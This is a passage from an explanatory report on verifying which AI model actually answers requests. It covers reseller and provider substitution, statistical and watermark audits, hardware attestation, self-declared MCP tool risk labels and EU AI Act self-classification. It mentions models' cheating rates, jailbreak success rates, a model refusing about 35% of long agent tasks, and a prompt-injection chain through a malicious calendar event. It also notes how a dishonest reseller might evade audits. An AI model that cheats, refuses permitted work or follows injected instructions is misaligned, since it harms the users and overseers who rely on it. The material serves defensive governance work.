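almost nine times the rate the insurer thought it had approved. The gateway's log would list Astra for every request. A few trial requests before signing the contract might all have reached the real model, and a reseller can change its suppliers at any time.

Substituting one model for another from the same company matters too. Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A rule that approved all "Gemini models" would cover models with cheating rates from 8.0% to 62.8%. The models also differ in how well they resist misuse. Single jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

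### When the provider itself changes the model

Honest providers also answer with models other than the one requested, often for safety reasons. In February 2026, OpenAI was running GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it considered highly capable at cyberattacks and cyberdefence. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company used automatic classifiers to look for suspicious activity among users of its coding tool, Codex, and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company acknowledged that this could affect legitimate security work.

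At first, Codex did not show all users a notice of the change. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a user reported that the tool suddenly became slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the reply of 12 February listed a version of GPT-5.2 as the model. OpenAI had only just begun adding notices to the tool, and a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes the company's plan to extend them to every version of Codex.

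The metadata therefore identified the model correctly before the user interface did. A gateway that compared the requested name with the returned one could have detected the switch at once. A gateway that recorded only the requested name, as PayPal's usage records do, would have logged GPT-5.3-Codex for work that GPT-5.2 had done. It would also have missed the warning that OpenAI's classifiers had flagged the account for suspected risky cyber activity.

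For customers who connect their own software, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to a model after detecting suspicious traffic, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". This suits a governance layer better than rerouting, because an error doesn't look like an answer from the approved model.

Anthropic had a more serious lapse in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5. Two accounts published by Tech Jacks Solutions disagree about the details. One describes safeguards that weakened the model's answers to certain requests. The other describes a switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and says Anthropic had disclosed the switch only in the technical document accompanying the launch. Both agree that developers received no signal with the reply, so even a gateway that checked every field would have found nothing unusual. Within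 two days, Anthropic had admitted making the "wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible.

Anthropic now marks each point in a reply where a different model took over and lists each model's usage separately, according to its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. API customers must turn fallback on themselves. They can name the replacement model or accept Anthropic's choice, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so a company can restrict fallback to models it has already approved. If it leaves fallback off, a refusal arrives as a technically successful response, and a gateway that checks only for errors will count the request as answered.

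In Claude's own apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label names the model that answered. According to Anthropic, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. If a claims handler used the app to summarise a claimant's letter, the contents of the letter could change which model summarised it. After a switch, the conversation stays on the replacement model until the user switches back.

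Fallback also affects the test results companies base their approvals on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, in Fable 5's scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included fallback answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. In a third test, Fable 5 refused about 35% of long tasks for AI agents. The switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response, so a gateway that read only responses would have missed it.

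### Complaints that the evidence cannot settle

Some users have accused companies of hidden substitution without being able to prove it. In November 2025, subscribers to the AI search service Perplexity complained that it was sending their requests to cheaper models while its interface still showed Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, attributed the mismatch to a bug, according to *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, a blog post by the software vendor remio. Subscribers could not tell a bug from a deliberate downgrade, because in both cases the interface would show a model that did not answer.

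In *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a user of OpenAI's coding tool reported that the usage page attributed most of a month's 8,558 exchanges to GPT-5.4, although the settings specified GPT-5.5. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had rerouted the requests or the page was wrong. A record of the model named in each reply would have helped the user find out.

Asking the model for its name can't replace such records. In *[Bug] Paying $250/month for Ultra*, a customer on Google's developer forum complained of receiving Claude Sonnet after selecting Claude Opus 4.6. The customer's evidence was that the model's output identified it as Sonnet. Another user replied that models may be unable to identify their own version. A model generates its name the same way it generates any other text, so the name can be wrong. A reseller can also instruct the model to give a particular name.

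### Names that do not promise a particular model

Sometimes a model name is an alias that can point to different models. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes one for cybersecurity customers, "gpt-daybreak-blue-latest". OpenAI publishes its default target, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that an alias's target can change and depends on the customer's access. Two companies could approve the same name and get different models, or one company could get a new model without changing its rules.

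Even when a name identifies a single model, it may not show which safeguards apply. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra refuses fewer cybersecurity requests if OpenAI has approved the project for advanced security work and the request explicitly turns this setting on. The model's name is the same either way. A company that wants to keep the more permissive version away from most employees therefore needs a gateway rule that checks the setting as well as the name.

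Other sellers disclose even less about what they provide. Zhang and colleagues found that service B, which a laboratory at a Chinese university runs, marks some of its models as having "Unknown sources". Service E labels some endpoints as distilled (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) or as having reduced capability. The researchers tested only endpoints that E described as official, yet two of the eight failed the fingerprint check. Buyers can use such labels to avoid endpoints of unknown origin, but an "official" label from such a seller is not much of a guarantee.

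A gateway can detect much of the honest rerouting by logging the requested and returned model names and flagging any difference. It needs a list of equivalent names, since providers often return a dated version of the name requested. It can also request dated versions instead of aliases where a provider offers them. Comparing names is useless against a dishonest reseller, who can put the expected name in the reply. Refusing to connect to resellers that won't disclose their suppliers is a stronger protection, and the gateway can enforce this rule because it chooses the endpoint.

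## Testing from the text alone which model answered

To check which model a reseller is running, a customer has to test the answers, and one answer is rarely enough. A language model chooses each token at random from weighted options, and two different models can easily choose the same words. If a claims handler asks for a summary of a letter, a cheap model and an expensive one might write the same sentence. The models differ in how often they choose each word, and those differences show only across many answers.

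### Why tests accuse honest providers

An honest provider's answers also differ from those of a reference copy of the same model, because providers run models with different settings. Temperature controls how often a model chooses unlikely tokens. If the odds of "house" over "home" are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are 81 to 1 at 0.5 and about 4 to 1 at 1.5. Truncation removes the least likely tokens, and penalties make a token less likely once it has appeared. A provider may also add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the customer never sees.

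*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an honest provider's settings mislead existing tests. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, in nine configurations that such a provider might use, and audited it with six published tests. Every test wrongly flagged the service as running a different model in at least one configuration, and three did so in every audit when reasoning was switched off. One of the three, model equality testing, measures the difference between a sample of the service's answers and a sample from the reference copy. Another, the rank-based uniformity test, ranks each of the service's answers among many reference answers to the same prompt; if the models match, every rank is equally likely.

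Sending more requests makes false alarms more likely, because the honest service differs from the reference copy and a sensitive test with enough data will almost certainly find the difference. When Lu and colleagues compared agents' behaviour only with the default configuration, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew fourfold. The rate never exceeded 3.9% when they compared the behaviour with every permitted configuration.

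*AgentProv* (2026) proposes a test based on which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes, because hidden system prompts change the wording so much. But when Lu and colleagues rebuilt the test from the paper, their version wrongly flagged 20% of honest services, even when those services ran in their default configuration.

A fair test has to check whether any legitimate configuration of the claimed model could have produced the answers. Statisticians call the assumption that one of them did a composite null hypothesis.

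### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for partial substitution, in which a provider answers most requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. The test relies on the fact that an honest setting such as temperature shifts all the answers together, while a substitute produces a few strange answers among many normal ones.

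The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. The copy reads each answer and calculates, at every position, how probable the next token was. Let qₜ(T) be the probability it gives, at temperature T, to the token that actually appears at position t. The surprisal of that token is

sₜ(T) = −log qₜ(T),

which is large when the token is improbable. Some surprise is normal, because a model often has several reasonable ways to continue. Let Hₜ(T) be the average surprisal if the copy had chosen the token itself, and σₜ²(T) the variance of that surprisal. The score of the whole answer is

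z(T) = [sum over t of (sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T))] ÷ √[sum over t of σₜ²(T)].

The numerator is the answer's surprisal minus the surprisal expected if the copy had written it, and the denominator is the normal spread of that surprisal. Suppose a 30-token answer has two options at every position, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The copy would choose the unlikely option three times on average, so an answer with exactly three unlikely choices scores 0. Each further unlikely choice adds about 0.6, so an answer with eight of them scores just over 3.

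The auditor does not know the provider's temperature, so the next step estimates it from the whole batch of N answers. It tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one, written T̂, that makes

|z₁(T) + z₂(T) + … + z_N(T)|

smallest. If the provider used a high temperature, every answer contains more unlikely tokens, and T̂ rises until the average score is close to 0 again. A substitute that wrote only a tenth of the answers has little effect on T̂. In one experiment, 10% substitution moved the average estimate only from 0.50 to 0.57, so the substitute's answers still stood out. Without this step, the threshold has to allow for every legitimate temperature at once, and detection fell to zero in three of the four experiments.

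The test then counts the answers that remain strange:

K = number of answers with z(T̂) > 3.

To decide how large K may be, the auditor runs the copy in a set C of legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits in each. For a configuration c, let q₀.₉₅(K | c) be the 95th percentile of K, the count that about 95% of honest audits do not exceed. The threshold is the largest of these:

τ = max over c in C of q₀.₉₅(K | c).

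The test flags the endpoint if K is greater than the threshold τ. Mei and colleagues used 16 to 19 configurations in each experiment, covering temperature, truncation, penalties, a default system prompt and compressed weights. For 200 answers, τ ranged from 5 to 8.

This limits false alarms to about 5% for any configuration in the set, but the limit may not hold for a configuration outside it. When the researchers removed the penalties from the set, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% in one experiment.

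### Results on real endpoints

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They accessed the endpoints through OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers. In one set of experiments, answers had at most 30 tokens and the auditor fixed the settings. In the other, answers had up to 400 tokens and each provider used its default settings. They also collected answers from six substitute models, for 143,955 responses in total.

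The researchers made the fraudulent batches by mixing answers from a substitute model with answers from their own copy of the claimed model. The table shows how often the test flagged a batch of 200 answers when each answer had a 10% chance of coming from the substitute.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
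| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The highest false alarm rate among the 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%, and 23 of them stayed below 1% for both short and long answers. After the researchers recalibrated model equality testing and the rank-based test to allow for the same honest settings, neither detected any 10% substitution in the short-answer experiments. They had adapted both tests to a limit of 200 requests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either would perform with far more data.

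The failures all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When its developer's platform supplied the long answers, detection was still 0% with 400 requests, and it never exceeded 7% even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. When another provider supplied the long answers, the test flagged 69% of batches. Detection evidently depends heavily on how a provider runs the substitute, and a dishonest provider that knows the test might find settings that hide one. Substituting an older model of the same size probably saves little money, so this may not be the most tempting fraud. But an organisation that had tested only the newer release would still be using a model it had never approved.

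The low false-alarm rates also exclude ten endpoints with unusual features, such as heavily compressed weights or the provider's own documented system prompt. The test flagged one provider that openly adds a system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. It also flagged five of the six unusual Gemma endpoints in more than 10% of audits with long answers. These providers may be honest about which model they serve, so a flag does not prove substitution. A flag can still be useful, because hidden instructions and heavy compression may also change how a model behaves in safety tests.

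### A cheap audit, but not a check on each request

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, so an organisation could easily afford to audit each of its open-weight endpoints every week. The test needs only one answer to each prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary ones. In principle, a gateway could therefore score a sample of its normal traffic, and a reseller would have no special test requests to recognise. Mei and colleagues used public conversations, code and mathematics, so the organisation would have to recalibrate the test on its own kind of work. It would also have to store prompts and outputs, which PayPal's usage records omit.

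Repeating a weak test makes it more likely to detect a substitution, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose each audit has a 33% chance of detecting a substitution, as with short answers from Qwen3.6-27B. Ten independent audits would have a 98% chance of detecting it at least once. But the honest endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate in that experiment, 3.5%, would have a 30% chance of being flagged at least once in ten audits. A first flag is therefore a good reason to run a larger audit, but not to end a contract.

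The test cannot determine which model answered a single request, such as one disputed claim at the insurer. With a threshold of 8, up to eight strange answers out of 200 count as normal, so one high score proves very little. People may also have used the answers before the audit takes place.

### Closed models

API-TAIL cannot test a model whose weights are secret, which excludes OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. For these models, an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the provider's official endpoint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five questions that ask for a choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. A model tends to pick some options more often than others, so the auditor asks each question 50 times and compares how often each option appears with 1,000 stored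 answers from the official endpoint.

For four models the researchers studied in detail, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test distinguished honest service from complete substitution more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. However, the test detects any difference from the official endpoint, including changed settings. Even minor changes, which included neutral system prompts and shorter output limits, sometimes led to frequent false accusations for GPT-6 Sol and two other models.

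Lu and colleagues avoid many such accusations by listing the permitted configurations in advance. For each configuration g, their test calculates a p-value, p_g, which is small if an honest service in that configuration would rarely produce evidence this unusual. It rejects the model claim only if

max over g of p_g ≤ 0.05,

that is, only if the evidence rules out every permitted configuration. One configuration has to explain all the evidence, including how the agent works and how it answers separate test questions. This prevents a substitute from resembling one configuration in its behaviour and another in its wording. For five closed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the method could detect at least 98% of complete substitutions without flagging any of the honest audits.

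Detection rates were lower, from 71% to 100% depending on the model, when a service used a substitute model for only about a quarter of its traffic. A reseller may also recognise an audit and answer it with the real model. Given ten leaked audits, a simple classifier identified more than 99% of audits that used invented programming tasks, but at most 1.1% of those that used new tasks from the same software projects as other users' requests.

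All these comparisons use the official endpoint as the trusted reference, so they can show that a reseller's service differs from Anthropic's but not which model Anthropic itself is running. An auditor with old reference answers might be able to tell that the official service had changed since collecting them, though a new setting could look much like a new model.

### A secret signature in the reasoning summary

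Checking the provider itself requires its cooperation. Many reasoning models show the user only a short summary of their working. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes SUMMARK, a method that puts a secret statistical signature in that summary.

For each model, a trusted auditor secretly selects about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor later counts them in a summary and calculates

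score = (count − usual count for that model and length) ÷ usual spread.

A different model should use too few of the selected words. The scheme works only if the provider lets the auditor study each model in advance, runs the add-on whenever it writes a summary, and cannot extract the secret word lists or copy the add-on.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on four small open models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Average detection was 99.9% for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for code. Unlike API-TAIL, the test works on a single response. Detection fell to 79% on average when someone reworded the summary. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate genuine summaries passed as the claimed model 63% of the time.

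The signature also covers only the summary. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer and the approved model write the summary, and the test would not detect the substitution.

### Proof from the hardware

Attestation offers evidence that doesn't depend on writing style. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider runs the model in a protected area of a machine that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. At startup, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

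Ordinary attestation does not identify the model, because the machine loads the weights after startup. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts open models, solves this problem with hashes, short codes that change if the data change. It divides the weights into small blocks, computes a hash of each and combines the hashes until only one remains. The hardware measures this final hash as part of the startup settings. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system checks it against the hash and refuses to load it if it doesn't match. In Tinfoil's tests, the check made loading about 80% slower, but the model then answered at full speed.

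For an open model, the customer can download the published weights, compute their hash and compare it with the one in the signed report. A match establishes which model is running. For a closed model, customers have no weights to check, so an unchanged hash shows only that the same weights are running each time.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to make that hash more informative. An evaluator's program tests the secret weights inside a protected machine and certifies the result, such as a score for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. The certificate identifies the weights by their hash, which the provider's server also reports when it loads them. A governance layer could then approve a model based on its certified results without anyone outside the company seeing the weights.

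Google Cloud already rents machines whose processors and GPUs support attestation. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a hosting service that includes a certificate with every response. Cohere offers open models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral on this service. The certificate covers, among other things, the firmware, the operating system's core and the program that runs the model. Cohere does not list the model's weights, so a buyer should ask whether the measured software checks them, as Tinfoil's does.

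Much of the published material on closed models consists of designs. NVIDIA proposes that providers deliver encrypted models to customers' own machines, where both sides could verify the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* includes attestation among the guarantees a service provider should give. Phala's product page *Anthropic* (2026) already offers Claude Opus 5 with attestation, but labels the attestation a "gateway report". Such a report is evidence about the software that forwards a request, but does not by itself show which model runs on Anthropic's servers.

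*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, reports that the protection slows most requests on NVIDIA's Hopper chips by less than 7%. It describes the need for the provider's consent as the decisive limit, because a customer can't turn on the protection or check it without that consent. Resellers with the most to hide are the least likely to give it.

Customers must also trust the chip manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the method requires particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A mathematical proof that the model did the computation would remove the need to trust the hardware. However, producing the proof took roughly 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally takes to read the prompt, even in the most efficient system the paper cites.

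A valid attestation shows that the software is what the customer expected, not that it is safe. The customer also needs to know that a particular answer came from the attested machine. Cohere handles this by encrypting requests with a key that only the protected machine can use. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard signed receipt that links the model's identity to hashes of the prompt and the answer. It is an individual draft from March 2026, not an adopted standard.

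Advertised protection is sometimes missing. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public tracker that tests such services, recorded that no attestation was available for one model at the provider Venice, although the model's name began with "e2ee", a common abbreviation for end-to-end encryption. A governance layer that relies on attestation therefore has to check it before sending a prompt, and send nothing if it is missing or wrong. Cohere supplies customers with a program that does this check and refuses the connection when the measurements do not match.

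## Tool annotations and the EU AI Act: risk labels written by those they describe

A hardware signature can show which program is running, but not how much harm it could do. To assess potential harm, a governance layer often depends on a risk label, a statement of how dangerous a tool, model or system is. The maker usually writes the label because it knows the product best, but it also has the most to gain from a reassuring one. Two examples of such labels are a set of yes-or-no fields in a technical standard for AI agents and a legal classification under the European Union's AI Act.

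### Four hints about a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. A company makes a resource, such as a claims database, available to agents by running a program called an MCP server. The software that runs the agent, called the client, requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The model chooses a tool, the client sends the call, and the server carries it out and returns a result. A governance layer can sit between client and server, where the list, the calls and the results pass through it.

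Since March 2025, servers have also been able to attach annotations to their tools. The maintainers explain the four main ones on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026).

| Annotation | What it tells the client | Value if the server omits it | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | No | Skip the request for approval |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes can destroy something, not only add to it | Yes | Show a warning first |
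| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No | Try again after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Whether it deals with outside parties, such as websites | Yes | Treat its output with suspicion |

Under the protocol's defaults, clients should assume the worst about a tool with no annotations, including that it may be destructive. Many servers leave annotations out, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a gateway that uses the annotations to sort tool calls into read, write and destructive ones, with separate permissions for each. The gateway counts a tool with no annotations as a write tool rather than a destructive one, so an agent with permission to write but not to destroy could call an unlabelled tool that deletes files.

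The protocol's developers knew from the start that servers could supply false annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting clients decide how much weight to give it.

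The current specification, from July 2026, keeps that position. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page states that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Documentation for the official C# software development kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. In practice, most clients trust any server that a user has installed, according to the maintainers' post.

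### Letting read-only tools run without approval

Suppose an agent prepares claims for the insurer, and an employee has to approve every tool call. The agent makes 40 calls per claim, 36 of which only look something up. Employees soon approve requests without reading them. The insurer therefore adds a gateway rule that lets tools labelled read-only run without approval. Employees now see four requests per claim, few enough to consider properly.

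The rule works as the insurer intends when the label is accurate. For example, a read-only tool called "find_claim" takes a claim number and returns the claim. The gateway receives the read-only label, the number and the returned claim, and the tool does nothing else.

A mistaken label looks the same. Suppose a tool called "next_claim" returns the oldest open claim and also assigns it to whoever called it. Its developer thought of it as a lookup and labelled it read-only. If an agent calls it ten times while searching for something, it takes ten claims out of other people's queues. The gateway receives the read-only label and the ten claims, but no sign of the assignments. IBM's documentation for its own gateway gives a milder example, in which a tool reads configuration but may modify a cache. IBM labels that tool as not read-only and advises developers to assume that a tool is destructive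 if they are unsure.

Now suppose an outside company offers a tool that checks repair estimates, and the insurer gives the company's server access to the photographs on file. The company labels the tool read-only, but the server deletes some of the photographs. Only an ordinary call and a plausible answer about the estimate pass through the gateway. It can't distinguish the false label from a true one, because the only difference is what the server does with the call.

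A label can also change after the insurer has approved it. Suppose "archive_claim" is labelled correctly in March, and each call to it needs approval. In June the server's operator, or someone who has broken into the server, marks it read-only. A gateway that follows the latest list will start running it without approval. The gateway can detect this change only if it has kept the March list and compares the two. If the operator changes what "find_claim" does but leaves its label alone, the comparison won't detect the change.

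The gateway can't rely on the server to announce a change. Under the specification, servers that support change notices "should" send them to subscribed clients, but they aren't required to, and other clients don't receive them. Clients may also keep using a stored list for as long as the server permits, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

A tool accurately labeled read-only can still leak data. A web search changes nothing, but it sends the search terms to another company. IBM's example of a tool that queries outside services is both read-only and open-world. If the agent put a claimant's diagnosis into such a query, the insurer's rule would allow it. The specification advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, partly to prevent such leaks. The insurer could also require approval for open-world tools, but this would mean more interruptions.

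The maintainers' post describes a related problem with combinations of tools. Whether an email search is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. It becomes dangerous if the agent also reads text from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions, and can send data out. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A label on one tool cannot describe the others. A gateway could block dangerous combinations because it can see every tool that an agent reaches through it. Several proposals would add annotations for this purpose, but the gateway would still need a way to check whether they were true.

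### Checks that do not depend on the server's word

The software vendor Stacklok suggests that registries of MCP servers could check annotations against the source code. Reviewers would confirm, for example, that a tool labelled read-only writes nothing outside itself. This would catch many mistakes and some lies. But reviewers would have to repeat the check for each new version, and it would cover only the code they read. When a vendor runs the server on its own machines, customers need something like hardware attestation to know that the server is running the reviewed code.

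Pinning guards against changes made after approval. The insurer stores the tool definitions it approved in March, and the gateway blocks any tool whose definition differs until someone has reviewed it, whether or not the server sends a notice of the change. If the insurer runs the server itself, it can also fix the server's version, so the tool's behaviour cannot change without a new installation. With a remote server, it can pin only the definition. Pinning also does not detect a label that was already false in March.

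Sandboxing restricts what a program can do, whatever its label. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, writes that in the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, annotations help decide when to ask the user for approval, while the sandbox provides the actual security.

The insurer could do something similar by giving the claims server a read-only database account. If "next_claim" tried to assign a claim, the database would reject the change, revealing the mistake. The insurer cannot put another company's remote server in a sandbox, but it can limit the data and credentials it shares. In the example of the deleted photographs, read-only file access would have prevented the loss.

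Finally, the insurer can write its own labels. Willison (2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg in which the user marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it performs a critical action that an attacker should not be able to trigger. The agent then avoids mixing the two colours. Kellogg calls the labelling a "chore", but it means the label is chosen by someone with no interest in hiding the risk. The gateway must tie each label to a particular server's address, because two servers can both offer a tool called "search" and, according to the specification, server names may not be unique either. The insurer can still misjudge a tool it has not inspected, so its labels work best together with restricted access.

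PayPal's rule that tags may never widen permissions suggests how the gateway can still use the server's hints. It can accept an unknown server's hint that a tool is destructive, because this only makes the rules stricter, but it should ignore a hint that a tool is read-only, because this removes a check. The insurer would then have to approve some harmless calls until it had examined the tool.

### When developers classify their own systems

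The AI Act regulates whole AI systems according to risk. It bans some uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The requirements fall mainly on the system's developer, which the Act calls the "provider" even if another company runs the underlying model.

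Under Article 6(3), a developer may itself conclude that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
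- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in a listed area.

A system in a listed area that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, always counts as high-risk.

Suppose a life insurer buys a program that copies answers from medical forms into a database. The developer could reasonably call this a narrow procedural task. If the program also estimated each applicant's health to help set a price, it would be profiling people and would count as high-risk. A gateway that stores the developer's classification would list the program only as "not high-risk", whether or not the developer had considered the second function.

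Nobody has to approve the developer's conclusion in advance. Article 6(4) requires the developer to document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and to give the document to national authorities on request. The developer must also register itself and the system in an EU database under Article 49(2). As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, lawmakers defined the risk levels, but companies must still assess risk themselves when they classify their systems.

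Authorities can later overrule a developer's classification of its system. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* summary, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt a classification evaluates the system and, if it finds the system high-risk, orders the developer to comply with the rules. The developer must correct all the affected systems it has made available in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority can take provisional measures, which may include taking the system off the market.

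A developer that fails to comply can be fined. So can one that misclassified a system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, according to the text of Article 80 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of a developer's duties. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones.

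### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but left the four conditions and the duty to document the assessment unchanged. It also kept the registration, which its preamble calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. Developers no longer have to summarize in the form why they consider the system not high-risk, or list the EU countries where it is available. They still have to name the condition they rely on.

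A customer who looks up the form-copying program will therefore find that its developer relied on "narrow procedural task", but not why. The full reasons remain in the file that authorities can request. The shorter entry also gives authorities less information when they look for suspicious classifications.

The amendments postponed some of the rules but not others.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
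|---|---|---|
| Classification and documentation for listed areas (Article 6(3) and (4)) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification of safety components and regulated products (Article 6(1)) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of systems that developers consider not high-risk (Article 49(2)) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Authorities' power to overrule a classification (Article 80) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

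Registration and the power to overrule both depend on a classification under Article 6(3), so they will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, a developer may call a product "not high-risk under the AI Act" without going through the procedure.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

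The amendments also strengthened central supervision. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. If a model company sold its own hiring tool, for example, the AI Office could demand documents, inspect the company's premises and impose fines. National authorities will still supervise some systems, including those used in policing and many from financial institutions.

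### How consistently people classify the same system

An honest developer can still choose the wrong category. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) had five experts classify two open-source systems. All five considered a hiring tool high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two experts commented that the documentation alone did not support the biometric categorisation rule that had decided the risk level.

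Two systems are too few to estimate how often experts disagree. *ExploreGen* (2024) covered more cases by asking three compliance experts to review risk levels that a language model had assigned to various uses of AI. It measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A score of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The experts scored 0.49, which the study calls moderate. If they would agree half the time by chance, this score would mean they agreed about 75% of the time. The study suggests that the experts may have defaulted to the labels they were shown, so they might have agreed less if they had judged fully independently. In one case, the model had rated identifying suspects in video footage as high-risk, but two of the experts thought the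 EU would prohibit it.

People who build AI systems also find the rules hard to apply. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff as they classified AI systems with an online questionnaire based on the Act. Researchers watched the first 11 and let the other 67 work alone. The study shows where the employees struggled, but it can't show how often two people would agree, because the employees did not all classify the same system.

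In the first group, five of the ten people who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool. Some participants in that group misclassified their systems because they considered possible misuse, when the question was about intended use. In the second group, 21 of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment, and the answer can depend on the details of 20 separate laws.

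Participants also had trouble with the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The 2026 amendments acknowledge that the old definition was unclear and replace it. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The first part of this test still relies on the developer's own statement of the intended purpose.

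Official guidance may make classifications more consistent, but the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Honest disagreement makes deliberate misclassification harder to prove, because a developer accused of it could point out that qualified experts classify similar systems differently.

### What a false label costs

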